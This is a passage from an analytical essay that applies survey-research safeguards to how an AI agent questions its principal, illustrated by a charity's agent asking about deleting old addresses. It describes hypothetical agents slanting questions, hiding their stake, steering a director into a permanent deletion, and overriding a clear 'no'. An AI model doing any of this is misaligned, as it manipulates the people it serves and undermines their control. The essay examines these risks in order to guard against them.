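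The rule against favouring an answer makes as much sense with one respondent as with a thousand. Suppose the director replies, "They are a bit of a nuisance." The agent could write "So you'd like them gone, correct?" or "Should I delete them, keep them, or do something else?" The first question turns a complaint into an instruction unless the director objects. Feedback can have a similar effect over time. An agent that answers every yes with "Good decision" and every no with "Are you sure?" makes refusing more tiresome than agreeing.

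Following these rules takes more judgement without a questionnaire. A survey interviewer has a printed list of permitted answers and only has to find out which one the respondent means. An AI can get even this wrong. In the first trial of the telephone interviewer that Leybzon and colleagues built, some people who were offered "very liberal" and "somewhat liberal" just said "liberal", and the system recorded "somewhat liberal" without asking. For the second trial, the team changed it to probe whenever more than one option might apply. The charity's agent has no list to check against, so it must first notice that "a bit of a nuisance" could mean several things.

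### Random assignment of interviewers

Interviewers affect answers even when they read from the same script, for instance through their age, sex, experience or motivation. To measure this, researchers assign respondents to interviewers at random (an *interpenetrated* design), so that each interviewer should get about the same mix of opinions. If one interviewer's respondents say yes more often than everyone else's, by more than chance would explain, the interviewer is probably the cause.

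University of Michigan's *Appendix A (Interviewer Design Effect)* defines the usual measure, rho, as the variance between interviewers divided by the total variance of the answers. A rho of zero means that it makes no difference who asks. The *design effect* is the factor by which differences between interviewers multiply the variance of the survey's average, compared with using a new interviewer for each respondent. With *m* interviews per interviewer:

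design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × rho

To derive the formula, take *n* interviews, and let *B* be the variance between interviewers and *W* the variance among one interviewer's respondents. Differences among respondents average out over all *n* of them, so they contribute *W*/*n* to the variance of the mean. Differences between interviewers average out over only *n*/*m* interviewers, so they contribute *mB*/*n*. The total is (*mB* + *W*)/*n*. With a new interviewer each time, it would be (*B* + *W*)/*n*, and dividing the first total by the second gives the formula.

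If each interviewer conducts 50 interviews and rho is 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98. A survey of 1,000 people by 20 interviewers is then only as precise as a survey of about 505 people (1,000/1.98) who each had a different interviewer. If half the sample answers yes to a question, the margin of error grows from 3.1 to 4.4 points.

These numbers are realistic. *The anchoring method*, a paper from Statistics Canada's journal, cites nine telephone surveys by Groves and Magilavy in which the average rho ranged from 0.002 to 0.02. If each interviewer did 50 interviews, the design effect would range from 1.10 to 1.98. For certain physical measurements, rho is about 0.30 and the design effect would be around 15. *Bounding Interviewer Effects* (Dillon, Karlan and Udry, 2026) also reports strong evidence of interviewer variance in nine large household surveys, both face to face and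 by telephone. Researchers often ignore the problem. A check of more than 1,000 papers based on a large American health survey, cited in *The anchoring method*, found no sign that any substantial share had allowed for interviewer effects.

Even with a rho of only 0.02, a typical interviewer raises or lowers the share saying yes by roughly 7 points when half the sample says yes. The total variance is then 0.25, so the variance between interviewers is 0.005, and its square root is about 0.07. With 20 interviewers, these effects partly cancel, typically leaving about 1.6 points in the average.

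Now suppose one AI system conducts all 1,000 interviews and raises the share saying yes by 7 points. No other interviewer offsets this bias, and the answers don't reveal it. Estimating rho requires at least two interviewers, so an analyst couldn't estimate it and might well report a margin of error of 3.1 points around a figure that is 7 points too high. If the researchers had picked the system at random from many that differed as much as human interviewers do, the formula would give 1 + 999 × 0.02 = 20.98, and the 1,000 interviews would be only as precise as about 48 independent ones. A given AI may have a much smaller or a larger effect than a human interviewer.

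Human interviewers can share a bias too. If all 20 interviewers raise the proportion answering yes by 5 points, their results agree with one another and rho is zero. With a single AI interviewer, the whole interviewer effect is shared. If the AI rewords the question each time, its effect on answers will vary between conversations, but any bias common to its wordings will remain.

Researchers can still find such errors by looking at the conversations. Leybzon and colleagues analysed the calls from the first trial and found that their system was recording "liberal" as "somewhat liberal". Comparing interviewers would not have exposed the mistake, since the same system made all the calls.

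Random assignment is impossible with one principal and one agent, but a developer could randomly assign thousands of principals to different AI systems and compare how often they approve what the systems propose. If principals chose their own systems, with charities mostly choosing one and banks another, a difference in approval rates could come from the principals rather than the systems. Survey organizations have the same problem when daytime interviewers reach more people who are out of work.

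### Published question wording

In January 2003, Pew found that 68% of Americans favoured military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule. When the question added "even if it meant that U.S. forces might suffer thousands of casualties", 43% favoured it. Someone who sees only the 68% figure cannot tell whether the question mentioned casualties. Pew therefore publishes the exact wording and order of its questions with the results.

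*The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) requires researchers to disclose the exact wording and presentation of their questions when they release results, along with any earlier material that might reasonably have influenced the answers. The June 2026 version also covers interviews by AI. Researchers must disclose the scripts, any instructions they gave to a chatbot, the tasks the AI performed, and the steps at which a human checked its work. AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026) sets out the same requirements for members of its Transparency Initiative. These disclosures are meant to let outsiders review the researchers' claims.

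The questionnaire is enough to show what a conventional survey asked, because every respondent heard the printed question. But a chatbot instructed to "ask the user to approve any deletion" could describe what it plans to delete as either "dead addresses" or "quiet supporters", so a reader also needs the transcript.

Showing the transcript to the principal, who has just read the question, adds little, but it is more useful to other people. If the charity's treasurer later wants to know why 4,000 records have gone, "the director approved it" is no more informative than "68% favour military action". A full record would show that the director approved the removal of "dead addresses" and had not heard about the 300 former donors. It should also include the agent's instructions, which might show that the developer had told it to keep interruptions to a minimum. Such a record is easy to keep because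 the conversation is in writing, and it works with one respondent. However, it can save the addresses only if somebody reads it before the agent acts.

### A questioner with no interest in the answer

Interviewers normally have no stake in the answers, but their clients may, so AAPOR's code requires researchers to name the sponsor when they release results. The code also forbids selling, fundraising and political campaigning disguised as research. In its guidance on best practices, AAPOR (2022) adds that nobody should use a survey to produce predetermined results.

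The best-known violation is the *push poll*, a political telephone campaign that pretends to be a survey. The callers want to change opinions, and they may never count the answers. AAPOR's statement on push polls, released in 2007 and updated in 2015, lists some signs by which people can recognize one:

- The caller asks only one or a few questions, all about a single candidate or issue.
- The questions describe that candidate or issue in uniformly negative, or uniformly positive, terms.
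- The caller gives no name or a false one, and evades questions about the survey.
- The organization calls many thousands of people, without drawing a random sample.

A survey can contain negative statements without being a push poll. Campaigns commission genuine surveys to find out which messages work, and these usually name the call centre, mention more than one candidate or both sides of an issue, and interview between 400 and 1,500 people. Fundraisers, like push pollsters, pose as researchers. In February 2017, AAPOR condemned a web survey by the Trump/Pence campaign that asked for donations at the end (AAPOR, 2017).

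Several of these signs are useless for judging an agent, because an honest consultation also asks only one or a few questions on a single issue and has no random sample. One-sided descriptions and evasive answers are still warnings. The director has reason to be suspicious if the agent mentions only the cost of keeping the addresses, or avoids answering when the director asks what it would lose by leaving them alone.

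AAPOR holds that the issues are the same whether a person or an automated system makes the call, so its distinction between open and disguised advocacy can apply to an AI. Advocacy is acceptable when the audience knows it is advocacy. The agent may write "I recommend deleting these, because each mailing to them costs £2,000", and the director can weigh that as a recommendation. Presenting the same case as a neutral question would be closer to a push poll.

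Polling firms often withhold the client's name during the interview because it could bias the answers, and AAPOR's code allows this. This practice should not carry over to an AI questioning its principal. Survey respondents have little to lose from not knowing who the client is, but a principal does have something to lose and needs to know about the AI's stake in order to discount its wording.

An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public account of how its models should behave, told models to avoid steering users with an agenda. Such a rule is harder to enforce than the ban on push polls. A push poll reaches thousands of people with much the same script, so recipients can compare what they were asked, journalists can collect examples, and AAPOR can investigate a complaint. The charity's director sees one question, which the agent wrote for that occasion and sent to nobody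 else, and a slight slant in it may look like ordinary phrasing.

### Confidentiality

People distort their answers when the truth is embarrassing. Pew notes that respondents understate their drinking, drug use and tax evasion, and overstate how often they vote or go to church. They do this more when an interviewer is present. Survey researchers reduce the incentive by promising respondents that their answers will have no consequences for them. Under AAPOR's code, researchers should restrict access to names and other identifying details, destroy those details when they no longer need them, and consider whether someone could use AI to identify respondents from the published data.

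Survey researchers can easily keep a promise of confidentiality because they need only the totals. They can report that 12% of 1,000 people evade tax without revealing anything about a particular person. When an AI agent questions its only principal, the total is that person's answer. The agent must also identify who is speaking, because only the principal has the authority to order a deletion. And the answer must have consequences, since the agent asks in order to decide what to do.

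Suppose the director promised the trustees a year ago to clean up the list. Answering "Yes, delete them" then makes a better impression than admitting "I never got round to checking which of them still give." An AI may have an advantage here, since earlier research cited by Leybzon and colleagues suggests that people answer sensitive questions with less bias when no human interviewer is involved. The advantage shrinks if the trustees can read the conversation later.

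A polling organization can publish its questions while keeping its respondents anonymous, but with a single principal, anyone who checks the record for slanted questions can also see that person's replies. The charity could limit who may read the record and for what purpose, but the record can serve as a check only if someone outside the conversation can read it.

The agent can also word its question so that either answer is easy to give. When Pew asks whether people voted, its question allows for something having prevented them. The agent could similarly write that some charities delete inactive addresses and others keep them for their records. Survey respondents may decline any question. The director may too, but the appeal still goes out on Monday, so the agent would have to decide what to do with the addresses without an instruction.

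### Three reasons for failure

Who could repair a safeguard depends on why it fails. Developers could restore much of the fixed wording by giving agents templates. An agent with a template would still have only one respondent, so safeguards that average or compare people's answers can work only across many principals. Neither templates nor more principals would remove the agent's stake in the answer, which depends on how developers reward the agent and on who chooses the question. Some safeguards fail for more than one reason, and the table gives the main one.

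| Main reason for failure | Safeguard | What it presupposes | What survives with one principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One respondent | Random question order | Many respondents, whose order effects offset one another | A fair draw, and some balance over many requests |
| One respondent | Split ballots | Random groups large enough to compare | Tests of templates that a developer runs across many principals |
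| One respondent | Random assignment of interviewers | Several interviewers with many respondents each | Comparisons of AI systems across principals, and inspection of conversations |
| One respondent | Confidentiality | Researchers who need only totals | Limits on who else sees the answer, and wording that makes either answer easy |
| Wording varies | Fixed wording | A script written in advance, and respondents to compare | Comparisons over time, if the agent repeats a template |
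| Wording varies | Neutral probes and feedback | A set list of answers, and equal information for everyone | The rule against favouring an answer, but not the ban on explaining |
| Wording varies | Published question wording | One text that matches every interview | A full record of the conversation and of the agent's instructions |
| Questioner has a stake | Disinterested interviewer | A person who asks but gains nothing from the answer | Telling the principal what the agent stands to gain |
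| Questioner has a stake | Rules against push polls | Many recipients who can recognize and report a slanted script | The duty to present advocacy openly as advocacy |

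## Whether interviewers should fix the wording or the meaning of a question

Some survey researchers doubt that people who hear the same words are answering the same question, and would standardize the meaning rather than the wording. In *conversational interviewing*, interviewers read each question as written and then say whatever will help the respondent understand it as the designers intended. An AI agent that explains its questions does something similar, so evidence that conversation improves on a script seems to support the agent's approach.

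### What a script leaves out

Suchman and Jordan (1990), in *Interactional troubles in face-to-face survey interviews*, used recorded interviews to argue that the standardized interview relies on ordinary conversation but suppresses crucial parts of it, including *repair*, the way people deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. In ordinary conversation, someone who doesn't understand a question can say so, hear it put another way, and then answer.

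Schegloff (2002), in *Survey Interviews as Talk-in-Interaction*, reprints one of their examples. An interviewer asks a doctor whether they are very similar to other doctors or different. The doctor says "pretty similar", then explains that most doctors turn to drugs or surgery while a small group prefers a more natural approach, and finally identifies with the small group. An interviewer who had ticked "similar" and moved on would have recorded the opposite of the final answer. "Similar" could refer to training, income or faith in drugs, and the doctor settled on a meaning only by talking.

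Schegloff, a conversation analyst, supports much of the argument but suspects the interviewer also influenced this answer. He guesses there was a short silence after "pretty similar". In conversation, a pause after an answer often signals disagreement, and people respond by backing down or adding an exception. Interviewers have used silence as a neutral way to get more detail, but here it may have helped cause the reversal.

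Conrad and Schober, in *Promoting Uniform Question Understanding in Today’s and Tomorrow’s Surveys*, give a plainer case of an interviewer not clearing up a respondent's confusion. The interviewer asked whether someone had done any work for pay last week. The person was still getting paid, but school was out. The interviewer said "it's your call", as the training required, and took the reply as a yes. Under the survey's definition the answer was no, and one sentence explaining that definition would have settled the matter.

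### Testing conversation against known answers

Recordings can show that misunderstandings happen, but not how often an explanation would correct them. To measure that, researchers need to know the right answers, so in an experiment published in 1997, Michael Schober and Frederick Conrad had people answer questions about fictional situations. Professional interviewers from the US Census Bureau telephoned people in a laboratory and asked 12 questions from government surveys about jobs, housing and purchases. The respondents answered from floor plans, job descriptions and receipts that the interviewers could not see.

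Half of the situations were straightforward. For example, a respondent asked whether someone had bought household furniture might have a receipt for an end table. The other half were complicated. For example, the receipt might be for a floor lamp, and the correct answer was no because the official definition of household furniture excludes lamps.

Some interviewers followed the strict rules, while others could explain the definitions in their own words, whether or not the respondent asked. Both groups got nearly perfect answers in the straightforward cases. In the complicated ones, people answered correctly 28% of the time in strict interviews and 87% of the time in conversational ones. Conrad, in *Conversational Interviewing*, calls this an increase of almost 60%, which must mean percentage points, since the share of correct answers tripled. The researchers built the complicated cases around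 points where everyday meanings and official definitions could diverge, so the 28% is not an estimate of accuracy in real surveys.

Schober, Conrad and Fricker (2004), in *Misunderstanding Standardized Language in Research Interviews*, added three intermediate methods, for a total of 55 interviewers and 109 respondents. The results for all five methods were:

| What interviewers could do | Correct answers in complicated cases | Median length in minutes |
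|---|---|---|
| Explain nothing | 28% | 3.4 |
| Read out the definition when asked | 59% | 7.8 |
| Explain in their own words when asked | 55% | 7.4 |
| Read out the definition whenever they thought it useful | 66% | 7.6 |
| Explain in their own words whenever they thought it useful | 87% | 11.5 |

Accuracy rose by about 7 percentage points with each extra minute, but extra talk was not enough by itself. In 46 complicated cases, interviewers read or explained only parts of a definition that were irrelevant to the situation, and people then answered correctly 33% of the time.

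Waiting for people to ask does not work well either, because someone who has misunderstood a word usually doesn't know it. Respondents who could ask for help did so in only 47% of the complicated cases. In a web version, people clicked for a definition in 83% of such cases when told to do so to be sure they understood, but in only 23% when told just that definitions were available. An agent that ends its message with "let me know if anything is unclear" gives the weaker kind of instruction.

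A principal has more reason to ask than a survey respondent does. In another experiment that Conrad and Schober describe, people using a website to look up a rent or a similar fact requested definitions in 47.7% of complicated cases, compared with 23.4% for people answering a web survey. The researchers' explanation is that a misunderstanding has no consequences for a survey respondent, while someone searching for information gets the wrong result. The charity's director is more like the searcher, since the charity could lose its records through a misunderstanding. Even so, the searchers did not request definitions in more than half of the complicated cases.

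### A national study and its cost

Real respondents might seldom meet cases as awkward as the floor lamp. Conrad and Schober tested this in *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey* (2000). Interviewers called 227 people across the United States twice, about a week apart, and asked the same ten questions about their homes and purchases each time. The first interview was strict for everyone. The second was strict for 118 people and conversational for the other 109.

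People changed 11.0% of their answers when the second interview was strict and 21.8% when it was conversational. A change of method could alter answers without improving them, so the interviewers also asked anyone who reported a purchase to list the items. In both rounds of strict interviews, 57% of the items fitted the official definitions, compared with 95% in the conversational interviews. One respondent told the first interviewer that five people lived in the home, including a sister at college, but changed the answer to four after the second interviewer explained that people living away at school do not count.

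The conversational interviewers also warned people at the start that official definitions might differ from their own, and urged them to ask whenever they were unsure. The study cannot separate the effect of the warning from that of the explanations, but together they made a large difference on ordinary questions that the agencies had already pretested.

The median conversational interview took nine minutes, compared with five under the strict rules. In a transcribed sample of the conversational interviews, interviewers went beyond the strict rules on 143 of 165 questions, although respondents had asked for an explanation only six times. The extra talk left the answer unchanged in 108 of those 143 cases.

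Better wording, which a defender of scripts might propose, works when people share a misunderstanding. Of 139 misunderstandings about moving expenses, 130 concerned two points, and adding "professional" and "not including your own transportation costs" might have prevented those 130. But misunderstandings about furniture involved 23 of the definition's 26 parts, and a question that covered them all would be very hard to follow. The charity's agent has an easier task than a survey designer because it has to prevent only one person's misunderstandings and can respond to those that show up.

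### Flexible interviewers and interviewer effects

Supporters of standardization also worry that interviewers who explain questions in their own words will each bias the answers in a different direction. This would increase the design effect described earlier, and the lost precision could cancel out the benefit of respondents understanding the questions better.

In *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?* (2018), West, Conrad and colleagues tested this in a national face-to-face survey. According to their companion paper, they drew a sample of employed people from administrative records, randomly assigned them to interviewers, and randomly assigned each interviewer to one of the two methods. They could check some answers against official records. Conversational interviewing improved the answers without substantially or frequently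 raising the correlation among answers collected by the same interviewer. Where that correlation did rise slightly, the reduction in bias outweighed the loss of precision.

Conversational interviewing can make a survey more accurate even when it makes interviewers less consistent. Suppose 20 interviewers question 50 people each, and half the sample says yes. Strict interviewing gives a rho of 0.02 and a result that is 6 points too high because people misunderstand a word. Conversational interviewing doubles rho to 0.04 but cuts the bias to 2 points. The variance of the result rises from 4.95 to 7.4 squared points. Adding the square of the bias gives a total error of 36 + 4.95 = 40.95 for the strict method and 4 + 7.4 = 11.4 for the conversational one. The square roots are 6.4 and 3.4 points.

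The loss of precision matters even less to the charity's agent, which isn't estimating an average across interviewers. But the finding does not show that a questioner can safely improvise everything. Hubbard and colleagues describe interviewers in this line of research, including those West and colleagues studied, as reading the same questions and explaining them with the same official definitions. The interviewers chose only how and when to explain. An agent also writes the question, and it often has no agreed definition to limit what it says next.

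### Conversational interviewing with opinion questions

Conrad and Schober did not claim that their results extend to opinions. They wrote in 2000 that it was unclear whether interviewers could explain an opinion question without influencing the answer, and they were still unsure in their later review. Such explanations are clearly needed, since they report that people's interpretations of terms vary at least as much in attitude questions as in factual ones.

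Hubbard and colleagues put the method to the test in June 2011 with 490 people who had just completed a telephone survey about the US economy and drowsy driving. Interviewers repeated ten of the questions, five factual and five about opinions, using the strict method with some people and the conversational method with others. The percentages of answers that changed were:

| | Strict repeat | Conversational repeat |
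|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| Opinion questions | 19.7% | 27.8% |
| All ten questions | 13.1% | 18.3% |

Hubbard and colleagues conclude that conversation improves understanding of both factual and opinion questions. This fits the earlier experiments on factual questions, but the evidence for opinion questions is weaker. A person's opinion of the economy could not be checked against records, and the interviewers did not ask people to justify their new answers, whereas Conrad and Schober's interviewers had done so for purchases. The conclusion assumes that extra changes in answers mean better understanding here because they did in the earlier study.

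The effect may also have been narrow. Hubbard, Antoun and Conrad (2012), in *Conversational interviewing and the comprehension of opinion questions*, a conference abstract about the same experiment, reported that one opinion question and one behavioural question produced most of the extra change. If a single opinion question had produced all of the 8.1-point average difference across the five, its answers would have changed about 40 points more often under the conversational method. The abstract is an early account, and another of its findings, about which interviewers produced more change, was not retained in the published paper. But if most of the extra change did come from two questions, the result is better evidence about those two definitions than about opinion questions in general.

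The published paper reports broadly similar results. When interviewers defined the labels on the answer scale, 40% of opinion answers changed, compared with 23% in the strict interviews. When they defined a term in the question itself, the figures were 20% and 17%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Interviewers could explain that drowsy driving was "extremely risky" only if it caused an accident every time, a definition that Hubbard and colleagues acknowledge was more extreme than most people's own. Someone who thought one drowsy trip in fifty ended in a crash might reasonably have called that extremely risky, but would have had to choose a milder label after hearing the definition, even though their estimate of the danger had not changed. Leaving this question out did not alter the overall pattern, so it cannot account for the whole result.

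### Clarifying a term and supplying a view

Questioners *clarify a term* when they explain what they mean by a word they have used, and they are the authority on that. They *supply a view* when they tell the respondent what to value or which considerations should decide the answer, both of which are up to the respondent.

The definitions in the 2011 experiment included some of each. Interviewers could explain that "morning" meant 4 a.m. to 10 a.m., or that a long drive was one of at least 30 miles. Neither explanation affects what a person thinks about driving while tired. Interviewers could also explain that being "better off financially" meant having more money left at the end of the month than a year ago. A person whose house had doubled in value but who had less cash to spare might feel better off, yet would be worse off by this definition. The researchers may have had good reasons to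 want a uniform measure, but the definition replaces the person's own idea of being better off.

A survey respondent has to adopt the designers' meaning, at least during the interview. The person with a sister at college learned only whom the survey counts as part of the household. When an agent asks about a request, it should usually adopt the meaning of the person who made it. The director said "Clean up the list," so the agent has to adopt the director's meaning, which it can't do by explaining its own.

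An interviewer who explains what a question means can come close to supplying the answer, as in an exchange that Schober and colleagues recorded. A Census Bureau interviewer asked whether anyone in a household had a business. The respondent mentioned Harry, who had done some gardening on the side since retiring. The interviewer asked whether Harry advertised in the telephone book, and then whether it was "technically" not really a business. The respondent agreed, but insisted that it was work. The interviewer was applying an official definition but, as Schober and colleagues note, she practically told the respondent the answer.

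The charity's agent could ask in the same way whether the people on the old list are still supporters: "Have they given anything in three years? Then they aren't really supporters, are they?" The agent would sound as helpful as the interviewer, but it would have made up the rule that a supporter is someone who gives money. If the director agreed, the agent might delete people who had volunteered on weekends for a decade.

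People accept such suggestions quite readily. Conrad, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Probing in Cognitive Interviews Can Promote Acquiescence*, studied interviews in which people answered draft survey questions and then described how they had understood them. The researchers devised an unlikely reading of each question. Interviewers asked one group directly whether they had understood the question that way, and asked the other group how they had understood it. On average, people in the first group fully accepted 38.6% of the unlikely readings, while those in the second volunteered only 9.6% of them as their sole reading. Including people who combined the unlikely reading with another, the figures were 45.2% and 22.8%. Part of the gap could arise because recognizing a thought is easier than recalling it, but Conrad and colleagues doubt that people forgot their own reading within seconds.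 A director who has not yet decided what makes someone a supporter may accept the agent's suggestion even more readily.

An agent should still explain things. Many terms in its plans have a correct meaning, and the laboratory results apply fairly directly to them. Suppose the director approves "archiving" the old contacts, believing that they will still get the Christmas card, but the software stops all mail to archived contacts. The director is in the same position as the respondent with the floor lamp. The agent knows what the software does and should explain it without being asked, because the director has no reason to suspect a misunderstanding.

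Suchman and Jordan's argument is a better guide than the experiments with official definitions when the question concerns the director's wishes. The doctor's elaboration was valuable because it revealed what the doctor meant by "similar". Likewise, the agent could ask what makes an old contact worth keeping before it suggests a rule of its own. If the director says "anyone who might still help us", the agent can ask whether that includes volunteers who have never donated. This isn't perfectly neutral, because it brings volunteers to mind, but the director still decides whether they count. The doctor may have taken the interviewer's silence as a sign of disagreement, and the director could take a request for detail the same way, so the agent should also say why it is asking.

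## When a changed answer counts as an error

If the agent asks whether former volunteers count as supporters, the director may decide to keep people they would otherwise have deleted. Whether the question made the director's answer better or worse depends on what we compare the answer with. Survey researchers can compare two versions of a question that ought to give the same result. Rugg's "allow" and "forbid" questions, for example, gave results 16 points apart. If both questions mean the same thing and share one true percentage, researchers don't need to know that percentage to conclude that the two errors add up to at least 16 points, so at least one version was wrong by 8 points or more.

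The agent has nothing like this. Suppose the director at first wants to keep the 4,000 addresses because some of those people might come back. The agent writes, "Each mailing to them costs £2,000. Do you want to go on paying that?" The director replies, "No, delete them." The change of mind doesn't reveal a bias, because the question contained a fact the director had not considered. The figure is correct, but the agent has not mentioned that archiving the addresses would also stop the mailings and would keep the records.

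A question *distorts* an answer when it moves the answer away from the one that should count as the person's own. There are at least three standards for deciding which answer that is:

- **Prior opinion:** the answer the person would have given before the question influenced them.
- **Informed reflection:** the answer they would give after learning the relevant facts and thinking them over.
- **Endorsement:** an answer they would stand by on learning how the questioner put the question.

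### Departure from a prior opinion

The agent's question distorted the answer by the standard of prior opinion, since the director wanted to keep the addresses and now wants to delete them. This standard protects people with settled views from an agent that wears them down. But it doesn't distinguish between an agent that supplied a true figure, one that invented a figure and one that kept asking. Correcting a director who believed that archived contacts still get the Christmas card would also count as distortion.

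An agent that followed this standard strictly would withhold any fact that might change the director's mind. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt similarly warn that if developers reward AI models for leaving users' views unchanged, the models might stop users from changing their minds even when users want to.

A question can also change an opinion without adding any facts. Baron and Leshner found that asking people for counterexamples to values they described as absolute made them less absolute about those values. Someone might say that no benefit could justify cutting down a forest, then think of a case in which doing so would save thousands of lives. It would be odd to treat the earlier statement as the true opinion merely because it came first.

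The standard fails completely if the director has never thought about the old addresses. The director then has no opinion for an answer to depart from, so by that standard even a heavily loaded question could not distort the answer.

### Articulated and basic values

In 1991 the decision researcher Baruch Fischhoff contrasted two views of how often people lack an opinion. On one view, people hold *articulated values* and already have a preference about whatever a questioner might raise, so careful questioning is a neutral tool. *Knowing What You Want* (2011) calls this view "an article of faith" among those who study such judgements. On the other view, people hold only *basic values*, such as thrift or loyalty, and must work out what they want in a particular case from those. *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2012) takes the second view, because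 nobody can know what they want in every possible situation. Both descriptions can fit the same person, as when the director has a firm policy on donors' privacy but may have no worked-out view about silent addresses.

The evidence for basic values comes largely from *preference reversals*, in which people rank the same options differently when asked in two ways that should be equivalent. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, concludes that people often construct their preferences while answering, and asks in what sense preferences exist if the order depends on the method. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, describe studies that compared cleaner air with better consumer goods, such as a camera. People gave the consumer goods higher prices when they priced each improvement separately, but preferred cleaner air when they chose between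 the two.

They also describe an experiment in which people rated how serious a loss to society a death from each of 34 causes was. One group compared each death with a loss of $1,000,000, and another compared it with a loss of $10,000. On average, the first group rated a death from alcohol at 0.91 times its standard and the second at 0.89 times. These ratings imply values of $910,000 and $8,900. Yet the two groups' ratings of the 34 causes had a correlation of 0.94. People seem to have had a fairly stable sense of which deaths were worse, but no dollar value for any of them until the question gave them an amount to compare with. Likewise, the director may be sure that former donors matter more than a tidy list and have no idea how much postage a former donor is worth.

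People who give inconsistent answers may still have a preference. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) points out that researchers can test for stable preferences only if they make assumptions about random error and about how people differ. Someone with a settled view will also contradict themselves if they answer carelessly. Carelessness does not easily explain a hundredfold gap between group averages, but it could explain many smaller reversals. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), which concerns the human judgements used to train language models, also distinguishes people who weigh legitimate considerations differently in different contexts from people who have no preference. It treats reactions to surface wording or order as a further problem, because a model should not learn them as preferences.

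### Helping people build a preference

If the director works out an answer while the agent is asking, no wording of the question can retrieve an existing one. Gregory and colleagues compare the designers of surveys that elicit such answers to architects, who build something defensible, rather than archaeologists, who uncover what is already there. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, use the same comparison and call for a "building code", or guidelines for avoiding faults in the construction. Since there is no true value to check the result against, Gregory and colleagues judge the process instead. For example, a good procedure should help people consider each aspect of what they are valuing and keep out aspects irrelevant to the decision.

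Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, argue that AI agents should help build preferences too. Developers often assume that users know what they want and only need the right clarifying questions. But someone buying hiking boots may never have heard of lug depth, a feature of the sole that affects which terrain is safe, and can't state a preference about it until the agent explains it. In their model of a user, CoPref, each feature of a product needs one of three kinds of help:

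- For *search features*, such as price, a question is enough.
- For *experience features*, people need to see examples before they know what they like.
- For *credence features*, such as the difference between two similar fabrics, they need an explanation.

The same feature can be of different kinds for different people. Saracay and colleagues had 25 people imagine shopping for a sweater and asked about ten features. Every participant requested examples or an explanation at least once. They then stated a preference in 85% of cases after requesting examples and 75% after requesting an explanation.

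The team then built CoShop, a test in which an AI agent talks to a simulated shopper for up to five turns, searches a catalogue and recommends five items. The shopper picks one, judging only by the features they have formed preferences about. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 94.3% when it was given the shopper's full preferences at the start. When it had to learn them through conversation, the shopper chose the right item only 27.6% of the time. None of the five models exceeded 56% in any product category, though newer models may do better. The models typically asked between six and ten questions and explained nothing. A fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked shoppers to confirm something they had already made clear. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 mini's item descriptions with complete ones, its success rate rose from 36% to 46%.

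This is a good argument against an agent that only asks questions. The director cannot prefer archiving without knowing what it does. But CoShop can't show whether an agent has built the *right* preference, because each simulated shopper starts with a target item that determines all their preferences, and the agent can reveal those preferences but never change them. *AcCoRD* (2026), another simulated shopping test, includes "triggered" preferences, which a user would be unlikely to have unprompted, but its designers also choose them in advance. The sweater study involved real people, but it counted any preference a participant wrote down, even though other examples might have led the same participant to a different one.

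*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) draws a more worrying conclusion from the same research. It describes elicitation as "itself an intervention in preference formation", so an AI that asks people what they want helps to determine what they will want. An agent that both shapes the director's wishes and carries them out could succeed by making those wishes easy to fulfil. Deleting 4,000 addresses is much quicker than sorting them into donors, volunteers and strangers, and the question about postage led the director to want them deleted. This could have happened without anyone planning it. Explaining more does not remove the problem, since the agent also selects what to explain.

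Both conclusions are right. An agent can't avoid influencing an answer the director is still working out, and saying nothing about archiving also influences it. The director needs the agent's help and a way to tell good help from bad.

### Departure from informed reflection

*(Re)Conceptualising ‘good’ proxy decision-making for research* describes medicine's standard for a good decision, which is that it matches what matters most to the informed patient. Patients often need help working out what matters to them in a particular health decision. This process is called *values clarification*, and *Clarifying Values* reviews methods for it.

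An informed director would know that each mailing costs £2,000, that archiving the addresses would also save this money, and that deletion is permanent. If this director would choose to archive, then both of the real director's answers were wrong. Keeping the addresses on the list would have wasted £2,000 a mailing until somebody noticed, but deleting them loses the records. The agent's question was accurate and relevant, but it moved the director from a correctable mistake to a permanent one. If the agent had mentioned archiving together with the cost, and the director had chosen it, the change of mind would have been an improvement, but it would still have counted as a distortion by the standard of prior opinion.

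Informed reflection does not produce a clear answer when a person's basic values conflict. *Recognizing difficult trade-offs* reports a survey of about 800 patients in family practices, who rated the importance of various values for their care at the end of life. The median rating was 10 out of 10 both for living as long as possible and for being comfortable and suffering as little as possible. Some ratings had very little connection with the treatment patients said they would prefer. A patient who gives 10 to both values has not decided how much comfort to give up for an extra month of life. Reflection might lead that patient to choose treatment that favors either value, depending on what came to mind first, as Zaller and Feldman's account of considerations would predict. In that case, the patient has no single reflective answer that a question could distort.

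The standard also attributes mistakes to questions that did not cause them. Suppose the agent sets out all the facts fairly, and the director misreads £2,000 as £20,000 and deletes everything. The director would have answered differently on reflection, but the question was not at fault. The standard can also lead an agent to override its principal, ignoring a clear "no" because the agent guesses that a hypothetical, better-informed director would have said yes.

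### Deliberative polls as a standard for AI influence

Nobody can observe what the director would say after ideal reflection, but researchers can observe what people say after a fair amount of it. In a *deliberative poll*, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, a random sample of citizens give their opinions on some proposals. They then read balanced briefing materials, discuss the proposals in small groups and question experts before giving their opinions again. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, use the resulting changes as a standard for AI. They think talking to an AI should affect a person's views much as taking part in a deliberative poll on the same topic would.

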